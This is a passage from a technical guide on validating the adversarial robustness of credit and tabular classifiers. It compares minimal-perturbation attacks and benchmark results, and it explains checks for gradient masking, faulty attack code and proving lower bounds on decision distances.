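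On image models, they found that FMN gave clearly smaller changes than earlier attacks in L0, L1 and L-infinity, and about the same as the best in L2. *HO-FMN* (Mura, Floris and colleagues, 2024) improved FMN by tuning it to the model under test. The software tries different loss functions, step rules and settings, with 32 trials for each combination, and keeps the settings that give the smallest median distance.

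At the usual budget, the best version of the tuned attack lowered the measured robust accuracy of each of 12 image models trained to resist attacks by 1.9 to 3.9 percentage points compared with untuned FMN. Both attacks ran on the same models, so untuned FMN had failed to find some nearby flips. One set of 32 tuning trials took 263 seconds on 128 images, compared with 7.5 seconds for a single run, which is short enough for a validation exercise.

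The loss function that usually worked best in their experiments doesn't work for an accept-or-reject lending model. It divides by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits, and such a model has no third logit. The plain logit gap is the natural choice instead. It is unclear whether tuning helps as much on tabular data, since both papers experimented only on images.

### Projected gradient descent with bisection over budgets

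Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the standard budget-bound attack. In L-infinity, it starts from a random point within the budget and repeats

δ ← Proj(δ − α · sign(∇f))

Every feature moves by α in whichever direction lowers f, and Proj limits each feature's total change to at most ε. The basic iterative method is the same attack started from the record itself, and the fast gradient sign method takes a single step of size ε.

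An analyst can turn PGD into a distance search by running a binary search over the budget. The lower end starts at zero and the upper end at a budget where the attack succeeds. Each step runs PGD at the midpoint. If PGD finds a flip, the size of that flip becomes the new upper end. If it fails, the midpoint becomes the new lower end. Only the upper end is a bound on the minimal distance, because PGD can miss a flip that exists within the budget.

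Mura and colleagues tested this approach on 128 images, using a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, and compared it with their tuned attack. Halving the interval from 0 to 32/255 five times gave a median distance of 0.054, compared with 0.053 for the tuned attack. That difference is smaller than 1/255, the width of the final interval, so it isn't evidence that either attack searches better. The tuned attack was faster, taking about 5 seconds compared with 18 to 20, not counting the time spent tuning it.

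Bisection over budgets assumes that an attack which succeeds at one budget will succeed at any larger one. A larger budget still allows every flip that a smaller one does, but the attack can fail to find them. In *TabAttackBench*, the basic iterative method's success rate against one kind of neural network fell from 100% to about 40% on a physics dataset as the budget grew, and from about 35% to nearly zero on a breast cancer dataset. The step size had grown with the budget, so the attack was stepping over the flips. Cutting the step size from 0.2 to 0.05 and doubling the number of steps to 20 removed the drops. A bisection that begins with a large budget could fail there, move on to larger budgets, and miss a flip close to the record. It is safer to begin with a small budget, double it until the attack succeeds, and keep the smallest flip from any budget tried.

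### Sigma-zero: the fewest changed features

Gradients are little help in minimising L0, because the number of changed features stays constant as a change grows from 0.1 to 0.2. Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2025), in *σ-zero*, replace the count with a smooth approximation:

Σ δᵢ² / (δᵢ² + 0.001)

A change of 0.3 counts as 0.99 of a feature, and a change of 0.01 as 0.09. The sigma-zero attack minimises the sum of these values divided by the number of features, plus a penalty that applies until the decision flips. The penalty is the logit gap plus 1, so the search concentrates first on flipping the decision and then on reducing the count.

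The approximation tends to leave many tiny changes that still count in L0. After each step, sigma-zero therefore sets every change below a cut-off to zero. The cut-off starts at 0.3, rises slightly while the record is flipped and falls otherwise. Sigma-zero returns the flip with the fewest changes. On one robust image model with 3,072 inputs, it changed a median of 11 values, compared with 26 for FMN.

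The constants suit features that range from 0 to 1 and need adjusting for standardised features. The attack also counts one-hot columns instead of fields.

For a loan form with 20 fields, a direct search may be simpler. An analyst can try every category of each categorical field and a fine grid of values for each numerical one, then move on to pairs of fields, of which there are only 190. Images have far too many inputs for this.

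### What the tests on tabular data found

*TabAttackBench* (2025) is the broadest comparison of these attacks on tabular data. It tests the fast gradient sign method, the basic iterative method, PGD, DeepFool and the Carlini and Wagner attack on eleven datasets. The four models are logistic regression, a plain neural network, and two transformers (TabTransformer and FT-Transformer), which learn how much weight to give each field based on the others. None of the datasets concerns credit or fraud. The closest is Adult, which contains census records for predicting income.

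In the benchmark, DeepFool best balanced frequent success with small changes. The three budget-bound attacks also succeeded often, but they made large changes. The Carlini and Wagner attack made small changes but often failed. On Adult, the average L2 change was 0.30 to 0.41 for DeepFool and 0.00 to 0.13 for the Carlini and Wagner attack, depending on the model. For the budget-bound attacks it was typically 0.64 to 1.96, though PGD reached 4.42 on the plain neural network.

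The Carlini and Wagner attack's near-zero figures come with low success rates, so the figures probably include failed attempts, recorded as changes of almost nothing. On two other datasets, the attack changed no features of the records it gave to logistic regression.

The 4.42 cannot come from the standard L-infinity budget of 0.3 that the benchmark gives for PGD, because with 105 columns that budget allows an L2 change of at most 0.3 × √105 = 3.07. The benchmark's appendix lists a budget of 1 for that combination. At that budget, PGD's random start alone can scramble the categories, which would explain why PGD changed about half the categorical columns while the basic iterative method, which starts from the unmodified record, changed almost none of them.

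The benchmark also reports that budget-bound attacks succeed with smaller budgets than DeepFool, but their budgets are in L-infinity, while DeepFool minimises L2. On the wine-quality data, with its 11 features, an L-infinity budget of 0.1 allows an L2 change of up to 0.33, so the same number is a much tighter limit in L2.

The comparison is cleaner on its electricity data, where every attack succeeded often. For logistic regression, the average L2 change was 0.10 for DeepFool, 0.17 for Carlini and Wagner, and about 0.89 for the budget-bound attacks. DeepFool is nearly exact on a linear model, so Carlini and Wagner's attack, which was limited to ten steps per weight, overstated the distance by roughly 70%.

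For lending data, the nearest evidence is the German Credit experiment in *Investigating Imperceptibility*. These are its results for a plain neural network:

| Attack | Success rate | Average L2 change | Average L-infinity change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign method | 77% | 0.59 | 0.30 |
| PGD | 79% | 0.58 | 0.30 |
| Carlini and Wagner | 62% | 0.44 | 0.36 |
| DeepFool | 81% | 1.13 | 0.42 |

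An attack succeeds here if the model puts the altered record in the wrong class. Flipping a decision that was already wrong makes it right, so an attack that flips every decision has a success rate about equal to the model's accuracy, which was 79%. DeepFool and PGD therefore probably flipped nearly every decision. An attack that flips nothing has a success rate about equal to the model's error rate. On a linear support vector machine with an error rate of 19.5%, Carlini and Wagner's attack had a success rate of 18% and an average change of 0.0001, so it probably flipped nothing.

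DeepFool's average L2 change was almost twice PGD's, although DeepFool is the one designed to minimise L2. DeepFool seems to have gone much too far on this curved model, but the comparison is unreliable. If PGD moved all 63 columns by the maximum of 0.3, the L2 change would be about 2.4, yet its average was 0.58. The researchers seem to have restored the categories to whole values before measuring the change. If they counted successes before restoring them, some of PGD's flips may not exist for any real application.

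Neither study supports relying on a single attack.

### A procedure for each record

Any confirmed flip gives an upper bound on the distance to the decision boundary, so a validator can run several attacks and keep the smallest distance found. In L2, DeepFool and the Carlini and Wagner attack take little extra compute, but FMN or its tuned version should be the main attack. For L0, sigma-zero should take its place.

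1. **Take the logit as the objective.** Subtract the threshold's logit, and check that the gradient is not zero at the record.
2. **Choose several starting points.** Use the record itself, a few random points around it, and the nearest records in the data that receive the other decision. Records of this last kind already lie across the boundary, so they provide a flip even if every attack fails, provided the move to them is a permitted change.
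3. **Run several attacks in the report's norm and units.** FMN and PGD with bisection over budgets are a good pair, because they fail in different ways.
4. **Turn each result into a real record.** Round the numbers as the form would, and restore each categorical field to one whole category.
5. **Confirm the flip.** Score the record on the deployed model at the real threshold, discard it if the decision is unchanged, and measure the size of the change after rounding.
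6. **Keep the smallest confirmed flip**, then bisect on the line back to the original record and confirm the result again.
7. **If there is no flip, record a failure.** A zero or the last size tried would be wrong.

The choice of starting point can matter more than the choice of attack. Cinà and colleagues tested an attack by Brendel and Bethge that follows the boundary from a point already across it. On one image model, the attack succeeded on 15% of images when it used its default start and on all of them when it started from another image in the dataset. On a different model, the default start did better, changing a median of 18 pixels compared with 89 when the attack started from a dataset image.

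### What bisection can and cannot repair

Bisection tests the point halfway between the original record and the flip. If the decision has flipped there, that point becomes the new far end; otherwise it becomes the new near end. Ten halvings shrink the interval to about a thousandth of its length. In the exponential example, they would bring DeepFool's 2.334 to within 0.0023 of the boundary. The reported distance should be the one to the far end, where the decision is known to have flipped, because the midpoint may fall short of the boundary.

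Bisection corrects any search that went too far in the right direction. DeepFool's jump of 74 on the probability, for instance, shrinks to 5. Because the reduction can be this large, it is worth bisecting every confirmed flip before choosing the smallest. Each bisection takes about ten model scores.

Bisection cannot correct a wrong direction. It shortens the flip that lowered debt by 1.90 only to 1.875, which is 25% above the true minimum of 1.50, because every point on the line leaves income unchanged. Bisection can also miss a nearer crossing on the same line. Suppose the decision is flipped between 30% and 40% of the way along, and again from 80% onwards. The first midpoint, at 50%, shows no flip, so the search moves outwards and ends at 80%. Scoring 20 evenly spaced points first would have found the nearer stretch.

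Categorical fields need separate treatment because no valid record lies halfway between "employed" and "self-employed". The analyst can hold the changed categories fixed and bisect only the numerical fields. If the decision stays flipped with those fields at their original values, the numerical changes were unnecessary. Bisection does not reduce L0 distance, because halving a change leaves the same number of fields altered. For L0, the analyst can instead reset the changed fields one at a time and keep each reset that preserves the flip.

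## Check whether the search stopped too far away

A confirmed flip may still be much farther from the input than the nearest flip. A validator can't detect this error from the reported distance alone, but can test for other signs of its causes.

### Searches that run out of steps or get stuck

The simplest cause is that the search took too few steps. In the previous section's example, FMN had cut the change from 1.90 to 1.62 after five rounds, which was still 8% above the minimum of 1.50. An analyst can detect this problem by doubling the number of steps and checking whether the distance falls.

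Steps can also be too short or too long. A hundred steps of 0.01 move a feature by at most 1.0, so they cannot reach a flip that needs a change of 1.2, and the score is still falling when the search ends. Steps that are too long jump over nearby flips, and the score goes up and down without settling. Plotting the score against the step number for a dozen records shows both problems. A wrong step length can also make an attack succeed less often as its budget grows, as happened in *TabAttackBench* when the step size grew with the budget.

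A search can also get stuck in a local minimum, a point where the score is lower than at every point nearby but the decision has not flipped. Suppose a one-feature model has the score f(x) = 2 + x − 4x³ and the record is at x = 0. The decision flips at x = 0.90, but at the record the score falls towards the left. A search that follows the slope in small steps therefore moves left to x = −0.29, where f is still 1.81, and more steps take it no further because the slope there is zero.

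A different starting point can help, because any start to the right of 0.29 leads to the flip. If the analyst picks starts at random between −1 and 1, each has a 36% chance of landing there, so five starts all miss the flip 11% of the time and ten starts about 1% of the time. With many features, the share of starts that lead to the flip can be much smaller. Getting different distances from different starts for the same record is a sign of a local minimum.

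### When the gradient misleads

Gradient masking occurs when a model's gradients are zero, noisy or misleading, so a gradient-based attack misses nearby points where the prediction flips. A common cause is saturation. The slope of the probability with respect to the logit is p(1 − p), which shrinks quickly as the model becomes more certain.

| Logit | 1 − p | Slope of the probability | Probability in 32-bit arithmetic |
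|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.0067 | 0.0066 | 0.9933 |
| 10 | 0.000045 | 0.000045 | 0.99995 |
| 20 | 0.000000002 | 0.000000002 | exactly 1 |

At a logit of 20, the computer rounds the probability to 1 and calculates a slope of exactly zero, because the largest 32-bit floating-point number below 1 is about 1 − 6 × 10⁻⁸.

PGD and FMN still take full steps when the slope is only 2 × 10⁻⁹, because PGD uses only the sign of the gradient and FMN divides the gradient by its length. An attack whose steps are proportional to the gradient hardly moves. With a multiplier of 0.1 and a weight vector of length 1, a thousand such steps at that slope cover 0.0000002 standard deviations. A slope of exactly zero stops all three kinds of attack.

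Saturation may affect only one direction of flip. At a logit of −20 the probability is 2 × 10⁻⁹, which 32-bit arithmetic can represent. An attack on the probability can therefore work for confidently accepted applications and fail for confidently rejected ones. Failures or zero gradients that cluster among the most confident predictions are a sign of this problem. It is probably more serious in fraud detection than in credit, where few applicants are certain to default.

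Searching on the logit avoids the problem. If the attack software accepts only probabilities, the analyst can divide the logit, measured from the threshold, by 10 before converting it to a probability. All decisions and distances stay the same, but a logit of 20 becomes 2, where the slope is 0.105.

Models with no defence against attacks can have this problem. Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (*Busting the Paper Ballot*, 2025) trained classifiers to decide whether a voter had marked a bubble on a ballot, a two-class problem like accept or reject. Against three undefended convolutional networks, standard attacks including PGD failed on some images even with no limit on the size of the change, because numerical instability made the computed gradients zero. The researchers knew of no earlier case of gradient masking in an undefended model. A loss based on the difference between the logits solved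 the problem.

Preprocessing can also hide the gradient. Suppose a lender sorts incomes into bands of 10,000 euros before scoring, and an applicant who earns 39,800 would be accepted in the next band. If the standard deviation of income is 20,000, the decision flips 0.01 standard deviations away. But small changes within a band do not affect the score, so the gradient for income is zero. The attack therefore does not change income and might report a change of 1.2 standard deviations in debt, which is 120 times as far. Rounding and capping have the same effect. A field has this problem if its gradient is zero but changing it by hand clearly changes the score. The analyst can replace the bands with a smooth curve during the search and confirm the flip on the real system, or use a search that needs no gradients.

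The last cause in this group is randomness. Some models score the same record differently each time, for instance because someone left on dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network. The noise can send the search in the wrong direction or make a bisection move outwards after one unlucky score. Scoring a few records twice reveals the problem. If the deployed model uses a fixed random seed, fixing the seed during the search removes the noise. Otherwise, averaging the gradient over 25 calls cuts the noise to a fifth.

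### Faulty attack code

Faulty code is hard to notice because it often returns a plausible number. The best evidence on how much this matters comes from *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, AAAI 2025). They tested 20 gradient-based attacks in 102 implementations, taken from six software libraries and the attacks' original code, on five image classifiers for CIFAR-10 and four for ImageNet. They report 815 experiments, but their breakdown of 510 on CIFAR-10 and 140 on ImageNet adds up to 650.

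Each attack can make at most 2,000 passes through the model per image, counting both forward passes, which compute the score, and backward passes, which compute the gradient. A typical attack therefore gets 1,000 steps. When an attack reaches the limit, the benchmark stops it and keeps the best flip so far. Many libraries return the last point instead, which may be worse.

For each image, the benchmark takes the smallest flip that any of the attacks found and uses it as a reference. It then measures how close each attack comes to the reference, a quantity it calls optimality:

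optimality = (ρε₀ − A) / (ρε₀ − A*)

Here ρ is the model's accuracy on unaltered images, and ε₀ is the smallest budget at which the reference flips leave no image correctly classified. A and A* are the areas under the robust accuracy curves of the attack and the reference, up to ε₀. As before, each area equals an average distance, except that distances above ε₀ count as ε₀.

Suppose a model classifies every record correctly, the reference average distance is 1.0 and an attack's average is 1.2. The attack's optimality is 1.8/2.0, or 90%, if the hardest record is at 3.0, and 4.8/5.0, or 96%, if that record is at 6.0. The attack overstates the average distance by 20% in both cases, so a validator comparing attacks on a single model learns more from the ratio of the averages.

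The table shows the attacks with the highest optimality, averaged over the models for each dataset.

| Norm | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | sigma-zero, 98.4% | sigma-zero, 99.8% |
| L1 | PDPGD, 93.2% | APGD, 98.0% |
| L2 | DDN and APGD, 92.9% | DDN, 98.6% |
| L-infinity | targeted APGD, 97.6% | targeted APGD, 99.2% |

APGD is a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. Its targeted form tries several other classes in turn, but a lending model has only one other class. DDN adjusts the direction and size of the change separately, and PDPGD is also related to PGD. FMN was among the top five in six of the eight combinations of norm and dataset, so it remains a reasonable main attack, with APGD or DDN run alongside it.

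In *AttackBench*, DeepFool was among the worst attacks in L2 on CIFAR-10, with an optimality of 41% in one library and 32% in another. It did best in *TabAttackBench*, but the other attacks there had either fixed budgets or very few steps. Nearly all the leading attacks in *AttackBench* normalise the gradient, so its size does not determine the step length, and none of the top-ranked ones uses a fixed step size.

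The same attack could give very different results in different libraries. In L1 on CIFAR-10, APGD's optimality was 90.9% with the original code and 26% with the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox. The toolbox restarts the attack five times by default, so the attack used up its passes before trying the smaller budgets. In the example above with the hardest record at 3.0, an optimality of 26% would mean an average distance of 2.48 instead of 1.0.

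Using an attack's original code doesn't guarantee a good result either. On ImageNet, APGD's original code reached only 36% in L2 and 39% in L-infinity, while the AdvLib library's version reached 96% and 97%. Cinà and colleagues note that the original code used the cross-entropy loss, which depends on the probability, whereas AdvLib used a ratio of differences between logits.

*Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) also reports programming errors that make attacks crash. One library's DeepFool fails on certain class labels, and another's L0 version of FMN fails when it projects the change. The poor defaults are more dangerous than these errors because the software finishes normally and returns distances that are too large, with no crash to alert the analyst. The paper advises practitioners to audit an attack's code before relying on it.

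All of these results come from image classifiers, so the ranking may differ on tables. On any data, the reference is an upper bound on the minimal distance because it consists of the smallest flips found, although Cinà and colleagues describe it as an empirical lower bound. An optimality of 100% would therefore mean only that no other attack did better.

### Missed flips on tabular data

The clearest tabular evidence concerns TabPFN, a transformer trained once on many synthetic tables. It makes predictions on new data without further training by taking the labelled training records as part of its input. TabICL works similarly.

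Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*, attacked TabPFN and TabICL on LendingClub credit data, web addresses that may belong to phishing sites, and records of intensive-care patients. They ran a gradient-based attack with ten steps, then a combined attack that adds a genetic search, which needs no gradients. They also ran a transferred attack, in which they gave both models the altered records that the combined attack had produced against other models.

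The table gives robust accuracy, in per cent, for the class an attacker would want to escape, such as bad loans. The budget was 0.5 throughout. The last column uses examples from whichever other model supplied the most effective ones.

| Model and data | Unaltered | Gradient attack | Combined attack | Best transferred attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN, credit | 59.6 | 22.4 | 9.2 | 9.9 |
| TabICL, credit | 59.6 | 18.5 | 10.1 | 8.8 |
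| TabPFN, phishing | 97.0 | 47.6 | 25.4 | 62.5 |
| TabICL, phishing | 96.7 | 82.9 | 20.3 | 17.5 |
| TabPFN, intensive care | 70.5 | 49.2 | 30.8 | 46.2 |
| TabICL, intensive care | 75.5 | 38.2 | 30.5 | 56.4 |

The transferred attack beat the direct gradient attack in four of the six rows. It also beat the combined attack twice, both times on TabICL and by less than three percentage points. On the phishing data, a validator who ran only the gradient attack would have estimated TabICL's robust accuracy at 83%, even though changes within the same budget could flip the prediction for most of those records.

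Scholten (2026) found a similar problem on medical data in a Leiden University bachelor thesis, *Investigating Local Robustness of TabPFN on Small Numerical Binary Classification Tasks*. The thesis compared TabPFN with logistic regression and a linear support vector machine on the Wisconsin breast-cancer data, which contain 569 records with 30 numerical features. The attack was L-infinity PGD with 20 steps and ten restarts. Before the attack, TabPFN correctly classified 139 of the 142 test records.

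The table compares how many records the direct attack flipped with how many transferred examples TabPFN misclassified. The transferred counts are calculated from the thesis's transfer rates and may include the three records that TabPFN already got wrong.

| Budget (standard deviations) | Direct attack on TabPFN | Examples from logistic regression | Examples from the support vector machine |
|---|---|---|---|
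| 0.25 | 12 | 37 | 45 |
| 0.50 | 24 | 91 | 96 |
| 0.75 | 42 | 117 | 120 |
| 1.00 | 56 | 129 | 129 |

The direct attack flipped only 56 of the 139 records at a budget of 1.0, which would put TabPFN's median distance above 1.0. The examples from the support vector machine show that the median is at most 0.5, so the direct attack overstated it by a factor of at least two.

It also made TabPFN look much more robust than the linear models. At a budget of 0.5, PGD flipped 94 records for logistic regression and 101 for the support vector machine, but only 24 for TabPFN. With transferred examples, TabPFN's count rises to 91 or 96, which removes its advantage. TabPFN could even be the least robust of the three, because its measured distances are only upper bounds, while exact distances for linear models are easy to compute.

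Scholten repeated the comparison on four more datasets, using a single-step attack because of limited computing resources. These are the counts at a budget of 0.5:

| Dataset | Test records | Direct attack on TabPFN | Examples from logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spambase | 1,151 | 479 | 955 |
| Connectionist Bench | 52 | 4 | 38 |
| Ionosphere | 88 | 50 | 61 |
| Haberman's Survival | 77 | 6 | 4 |

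The pattern is clear on Spambase and weaker on Ionosphere. On Ionosphere, examples from the support vector machine did little better than the direct attack (56 against 50). Connectionist Bench has few records. Haberman's Survival is uninformative because the attack on logistic regression produced only five examples.

A single-step attack is also so weak that withstanding it is little evidence of robustness. On synthetic data, TabPFN looked more robust than the linear models under the single-step attack, but most of that advantage disappeared under PGD.

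This is a bachelor thesis, which carries less weight than a peer-reviewed paper, and its main result relies on one small dataset. Still, anyone can check whether a transferred example changes TabPFN's prediction, and the code is public. Scholten's explanation for why the direct attack failed, the shape of TabPFN's gradients, is less certain. The attack used the cross-entropy loss, and classifiers are usually very accurate on the breast-cancer data, so saturation of the loss might explain part of the gap. An attack on the logit would have tested this.

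### The checks, in order

The validator should first run the attack with no limit on the size of the change. If the model gives both decisions somewhere in the permitted range and the attack still fails on some records, there is a bug or the gradients are unusable.

The remaining checks can use a random sample of perhaps 200 records. The distances are best compared record by record, because a 3% fall in the average could mean a small drop for every record or a 60% drop for one record in twenty.

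1. Add steps, then restarts. If doubling the steps lowers the distances, the search had not finished. If only restarts help, it was getting stuck in local minima. For TabPFN on the breast-cancer data, Scholten found that going from five to ten restarts helped more consistently than adding steps.

2. Change the loss. If the distances fall when the attack uses the logit instead of the probability or the cross-entropy, the outputs were saturated. Dividing the logit by 10, as described above, should leave the distances unchanged. If it doesn't, the attack is sensitive to the scale of the output.

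3. Try transferred examples. The validator trains several stand-in models on the production model's own decisions, finds flips on them, scores these records on the production model and bisects the ones that flip. A nearer flip proves that the direct attack missed it, and many of them suggest gradient masking. If nothing transfers, that says little, because the choice of stand-in matters so much. On the credit data, examples from one neural network cut TabPFN's robust accuracy to 9.9%, while examples from another cut it only to 52.1%.

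4. Run a gradient-free attack, such as Boundary, HopSkipJump or a genetic search. Such an attack has less information than a gradient-based one, so if it finds nearer flips, the gradients are probably misleading. It needs plenty of time. When Djilani and colleagues raised the genetic search from 50 to 200 rounds, robust accuracy on the phishing data more than halved for both models. Varying the number of gradient steps between 5 and 20 made little difference.

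5. Search from records of the other class. If an attack reports a distance of 2.4 for a rejected application, but an accepted one lies 1.1 away and the change between them is permitted, the attack has failed. The validator can bisect between the two and then follow the boundary towards the original. A nearer flip suggests that the search from the original record met a local minimum or a zero gradient. With many features, even the nearest record may be far away, so passing this check is weak evidence.

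6. Test the attack on a model whose distance is known exactly. For logistic regression, the formula |f(x)|/‖w‖_q gives the minimal distance when every change is permitted, and a good attack should come within about 1% of it. A larger gap points to the code, the units, the threshold or the settings, because a linear model has no local minima in which to get stuck.

The last check can also test for saturation. In the earlier linear example, multiplying the weights and intercept by 14 raises the logit from 1.5 to 21, but the distance stays at 1.5. For a curved boundary, the validator can use f(x) = ‖x − c‖² − 4, whose boundary in L2 is a sphere of radius 2 around c. A record 3 units from c is exactly 1 unit from the boundary.

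If the attack fails on the known model, the validator should fix the attack before interpreting any other result. If it passes on the known model but the third, fourth or fifth check finds much nearer flips on the real model, the direct gradient search is unreliable for the real model.

### Why agreement among attacks is not proof

Different attacks can give the same result because they share a weakness. In the one-feature example, every attack that follows the slope in small steps from the original record stops at x = −0.29, so adding more of these attacks would give the same result and still miss the flip at 0.90. Five versions of the direct attack on TabPFN, with different numbers of steps and restarts, all missed flips that examples from a linear model revealed.

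Rare flips cause the same problem. Suppose only one random start in a thousand leads to the nearest flip. Ten attacks with ten starts each would together miss it about 90% of the time, and they might all return the same larger distance.

Agreement between methods is more convincing when they use different information, such as a gradient-based attack, a genetic search and a search that starts from the other class. Even if they agree, only a proven lower bound can rule out a closer point where the prediction changes. Without one, the report should give an average distance of 1.2 as "at most 1.2" and list the attacks and checks used.

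## Find estimates that are too small, and prove lower bounds

A reported distance can be too small only if no one has confirmed that a change of that size flips the prediction. Such figures most often come from the one-step linear estimate, which is popular because it needs only one gradient and no search.

### The one-step linear estimate

The estimate divides the gap between the score and the threshold by the length of the gradient at the record:

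|f(x)| / ‖∇f(x)‖_q

This is the formula for a linear model with the gradient in place of the weights. In L2 it is also the length of DeepFool's first jump. A linear model has the same gradient everywhere, so the estimate is exact. On a curved model, the estimate assumes that the score keeps falling at the same rate as at the record. Two one-feature models show that the estimate can be too large or too small.

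| Model | Record | f | Slope | Estimate | True distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| exp(−x) − 0.1 | x = 0 | 0.9 | −1 | 0.9 | 2.303 |
| 4 − x² | x = 1 | 3 | −2 | 1.5 | 1 |

In the first model, the slope flattens from −1 to −0.1 on the way to the boundary, so the boundary is farther away than estimated. In the second, the slope steepens from −2 to −4, so the boundary is nearer than estimated.

The direction of the error is predictable in two cases. If f is positive at the record and convex, its graph never falls below a tangent, so f(x + δ) is at least f(x) + ∇f(x)·δ. By Hölder's inequality, that sum can't reach zero unless δ is at least as large as the estimate, so the estimate is a lower bound on the distance to the boundary. If f is concave, the inequality reverses and the estimate is an upper bound. A convex f therefore gives a lower bound for rejected applications but an upper bound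 for accepted ones, because for those the search uses −f, which is concave.

Neural networks are usually neither convex nor concave, so an analyst can't tell whether the estimate for a given record is too large or too small. The estimate can also point in the wrong direction. For the earlier model f(x) = 2 + x − 4x³ at x = 0, the estimated boundary is 2.0 to the left, but the actual boundary is 0.90 to the right.

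### Why the estimate is not a safe lower bound

Some papers nevertheless treat the estimate as a lower bound. *When Interpretability Becomes a Liability* (Sridhar, 2026) studies image classifiers that first predict readable concepts, such as the shape of a bird's beak, and then choose a class from those concepts. It claims that linear analysis of nonlinear classifiers gives "conservative lower bounds on the true minimal perturbation", because the error of a linear approximation grows with the square of the change. This limits the size of the error but not its direction, so the estimate can still be too large. The model 4 − x² has this kind of error, and its estimate is 50% too large. The paper's experiments don't depend on the claim because they use a linear classifier on top of the concepts.

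Yousefzadeh and O'Leary (2019), in *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks*, made an early measurement of the one-step estimate's error. They trained a network with 12 hidden layers to tell ships from planes in CIFAR-10, with each image summarised by 200 wavelet coefficients. For each image, they searched for the closest point at which the two classes tie, and compared its L2 distance from the image with the one-step estimate. The estimate was too small by a factor of about 2 for images within 0.01 of the boundary, and by a factor of 20 or more for some images farther away.

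Their reference distances were not certified, and the search can end in a local minimum. The optimisation algorithms they tried almost always agreed, but interior-point algorithms found closer points for fewer than 5% of images. If even closer points exist, the true factors are below 2 and 20. This is unlikely to explain the whole gap, since the references would have to be 20 times too large.

The gradient's direction was more useful than the estimate. When Yousefzadeh and O'Leary searched in that direction for the actual crossing, the distance to it averaged 1.06 times the shortest they had found. But for 7% of images, the line left the range of valid images before it crossed the boundary.

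Other networks gave less encouraging results. Brau, Rossolini and colleagues (2022), in *On the Minimal Adversarial Perturbation for Deep Neural Networks*, ran the same kind of search on four image networks. Their reference distances came from an attack that, like Carlini and Wagner's, penalises a failure to flip. These are the average L2 distances:

| Dataset | Crossing along the gradient | Reference | Ratio |
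|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 1.65 | 1.33 | 1.24 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 0.74 | 0.42 | 1.78 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.09 | 0.49 | 2.22 |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 3.67 | 2.62 | 1.40 |

Searching for the crossing is still worthwhile because it takes only a few more model scores than the one-step estimate, which could be too large or too small. The crossing gives a flip that the analyst can confirm, and the distance to that flip is an upper bound on the distance to the boundary.

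Yousefzadeh and O'Leary also give an example of an estimate that is too large. An attack with an L2 budget of 0.5 returned a change of 0.494 for an image that had a boundary point only 0.178 away. The line from the image to the attack's result crosses the boundary much earlier, so bisection along that line would have removed a large part of the excess.

### A linearised distance for tabular data

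*FaiR-N* (Sharma, Gee and colleagues, 2020) uses a simplified form of the one-step linear estimate to train networks on financial and healthcare data. Besides accuracy, the training aims to make rejected people in two groups, such as men and women, equally far from the boundary on average, and to move all records farther from it. To speed up training, the method drops the gradient from the estimate, leaving only the logit gap.

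Sharma and colleagues argue that the gap and the distance agree near the boundary, but their proof assumes that the gap's gradient has a length of about 1 there. This is not true in general, because scaling up a model's weights increases the gap without moving the boundary. Training that rewards large gaps can therefore increase them without making any record harder to flip. They also checked the trained networks with a slower method that measures distance in the inputs, which is better evidence than the gap.

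*FaiR-N* also derives what happens when an analyst applies the estimate to probabilities instead of logits. For a threshold of 0.5, a weight vector of length 1 and a logit gap of z, the estimate becomes

(e^z − e^−z) / 2

The true distance in this linear model is z. At z = 5 the formula gives 74.2, which matches DeepFool's first step when it was run on the probability in the earlier example. At z = 1 it gives 1.18, so the error is much smaller near the boundary.

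### Flips that are not flips

A search can also report a distance that is too small because the point it finds is not a real flip. This can happen if a point where the score f is exactly zero counts as a flip, as Fawzi and colleagues assume. The assumption is harmless where the score crosses zero, because real flips lie just beyond that point, but a score can also touch zero and turn back. For example, suppose f(x) = (x − 1)²(3 − x) and the record is at x = 0. The score is zero at x = 1, positive on both sides of it, and negative only beyond x = 3. A search for f = 0 would report a distance of 1, but the nearest flip is 3 away.

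Stopping when the score is *close* to the threshold causes the same error. With a tolerance of 0.01, a search on this model stops at about x = 0.93. Brau and colleagues' reference search avoids this by stopping only when the score is past the threshold and within 0.00005 of it. The attack in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) takes a small extra step to help it cross the threshold, as DeepFool does.

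Rounding can undo a flip. Suppose the decision on an application flips when years in the current job rise by 0.4, and the feature has a standard deviation of five years. The search returns a distance of 0.08, but the form accepts only whole years, so the smallest usable change is one year, or 0.20. The exact minimum over fractional changes would be a lower bound on the distance when only whole years are allowed, because allowing fractions only adds options. But a search may not find that minimum, so in general the size of an unrounded flip is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the whole-year distance.

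The tested model may also differ from the deployed one. Suppose the production system uses less precise arithmetic, and its logits differ from those of the validator's copy by up to 0.02. A flip on the copy is certain to hold in production only if its logit is more than 0.02 past the threshold. If the weight vector has length 1, requiring this margin adds 0.02 to the distance. Similarly, a lower bound proved on the copy covers the production system only if the copy's logit stays more than 0.02 short of the threshold. Retraining, new rules for missing values and a changed threshold can cause larger differences, so the validator must rescore old flips after any of them.

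Finally, an analyst may fill in an arbitrary distance when the search fails. On a model trained to resist attacks, Siedel and colleagues found no change that flipped the prediction for 4% of images, and assigned those images the largest distance found for any other image. This is better than dropping them, but their true distances may be larger, so the average is no longer guaranteed to be an upper bound on the true average.

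### How to prove that no flip is nearby

Proving a lower bound requires an argument that covers every permitted change up to some size, including changes no search has tried. The simplest argument uses a *Lipschitz constant*, a number L such that the score changes by at most L per unit of change in the input. The score f(x) then can't reach the threshold at any distance less than f(x)/L.

This bound has the same form as the one-step estimate, but L must be at least the steepest slope anywhere in the region, while the estimate uses the slope at one point. For the model 4 − x² with the record at x = 1, the slope is never steeper than 4 within a distance of 1, so no flip can be closer than 3/4 = 0.75. The true distance is 1, and the one-step estimate was 1.5. Sridhar's paper also gives a valid bound of this type. If the concepts change by at most L per unit of change in the image, changing the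 concepts by s requires an image change of at least s/L.

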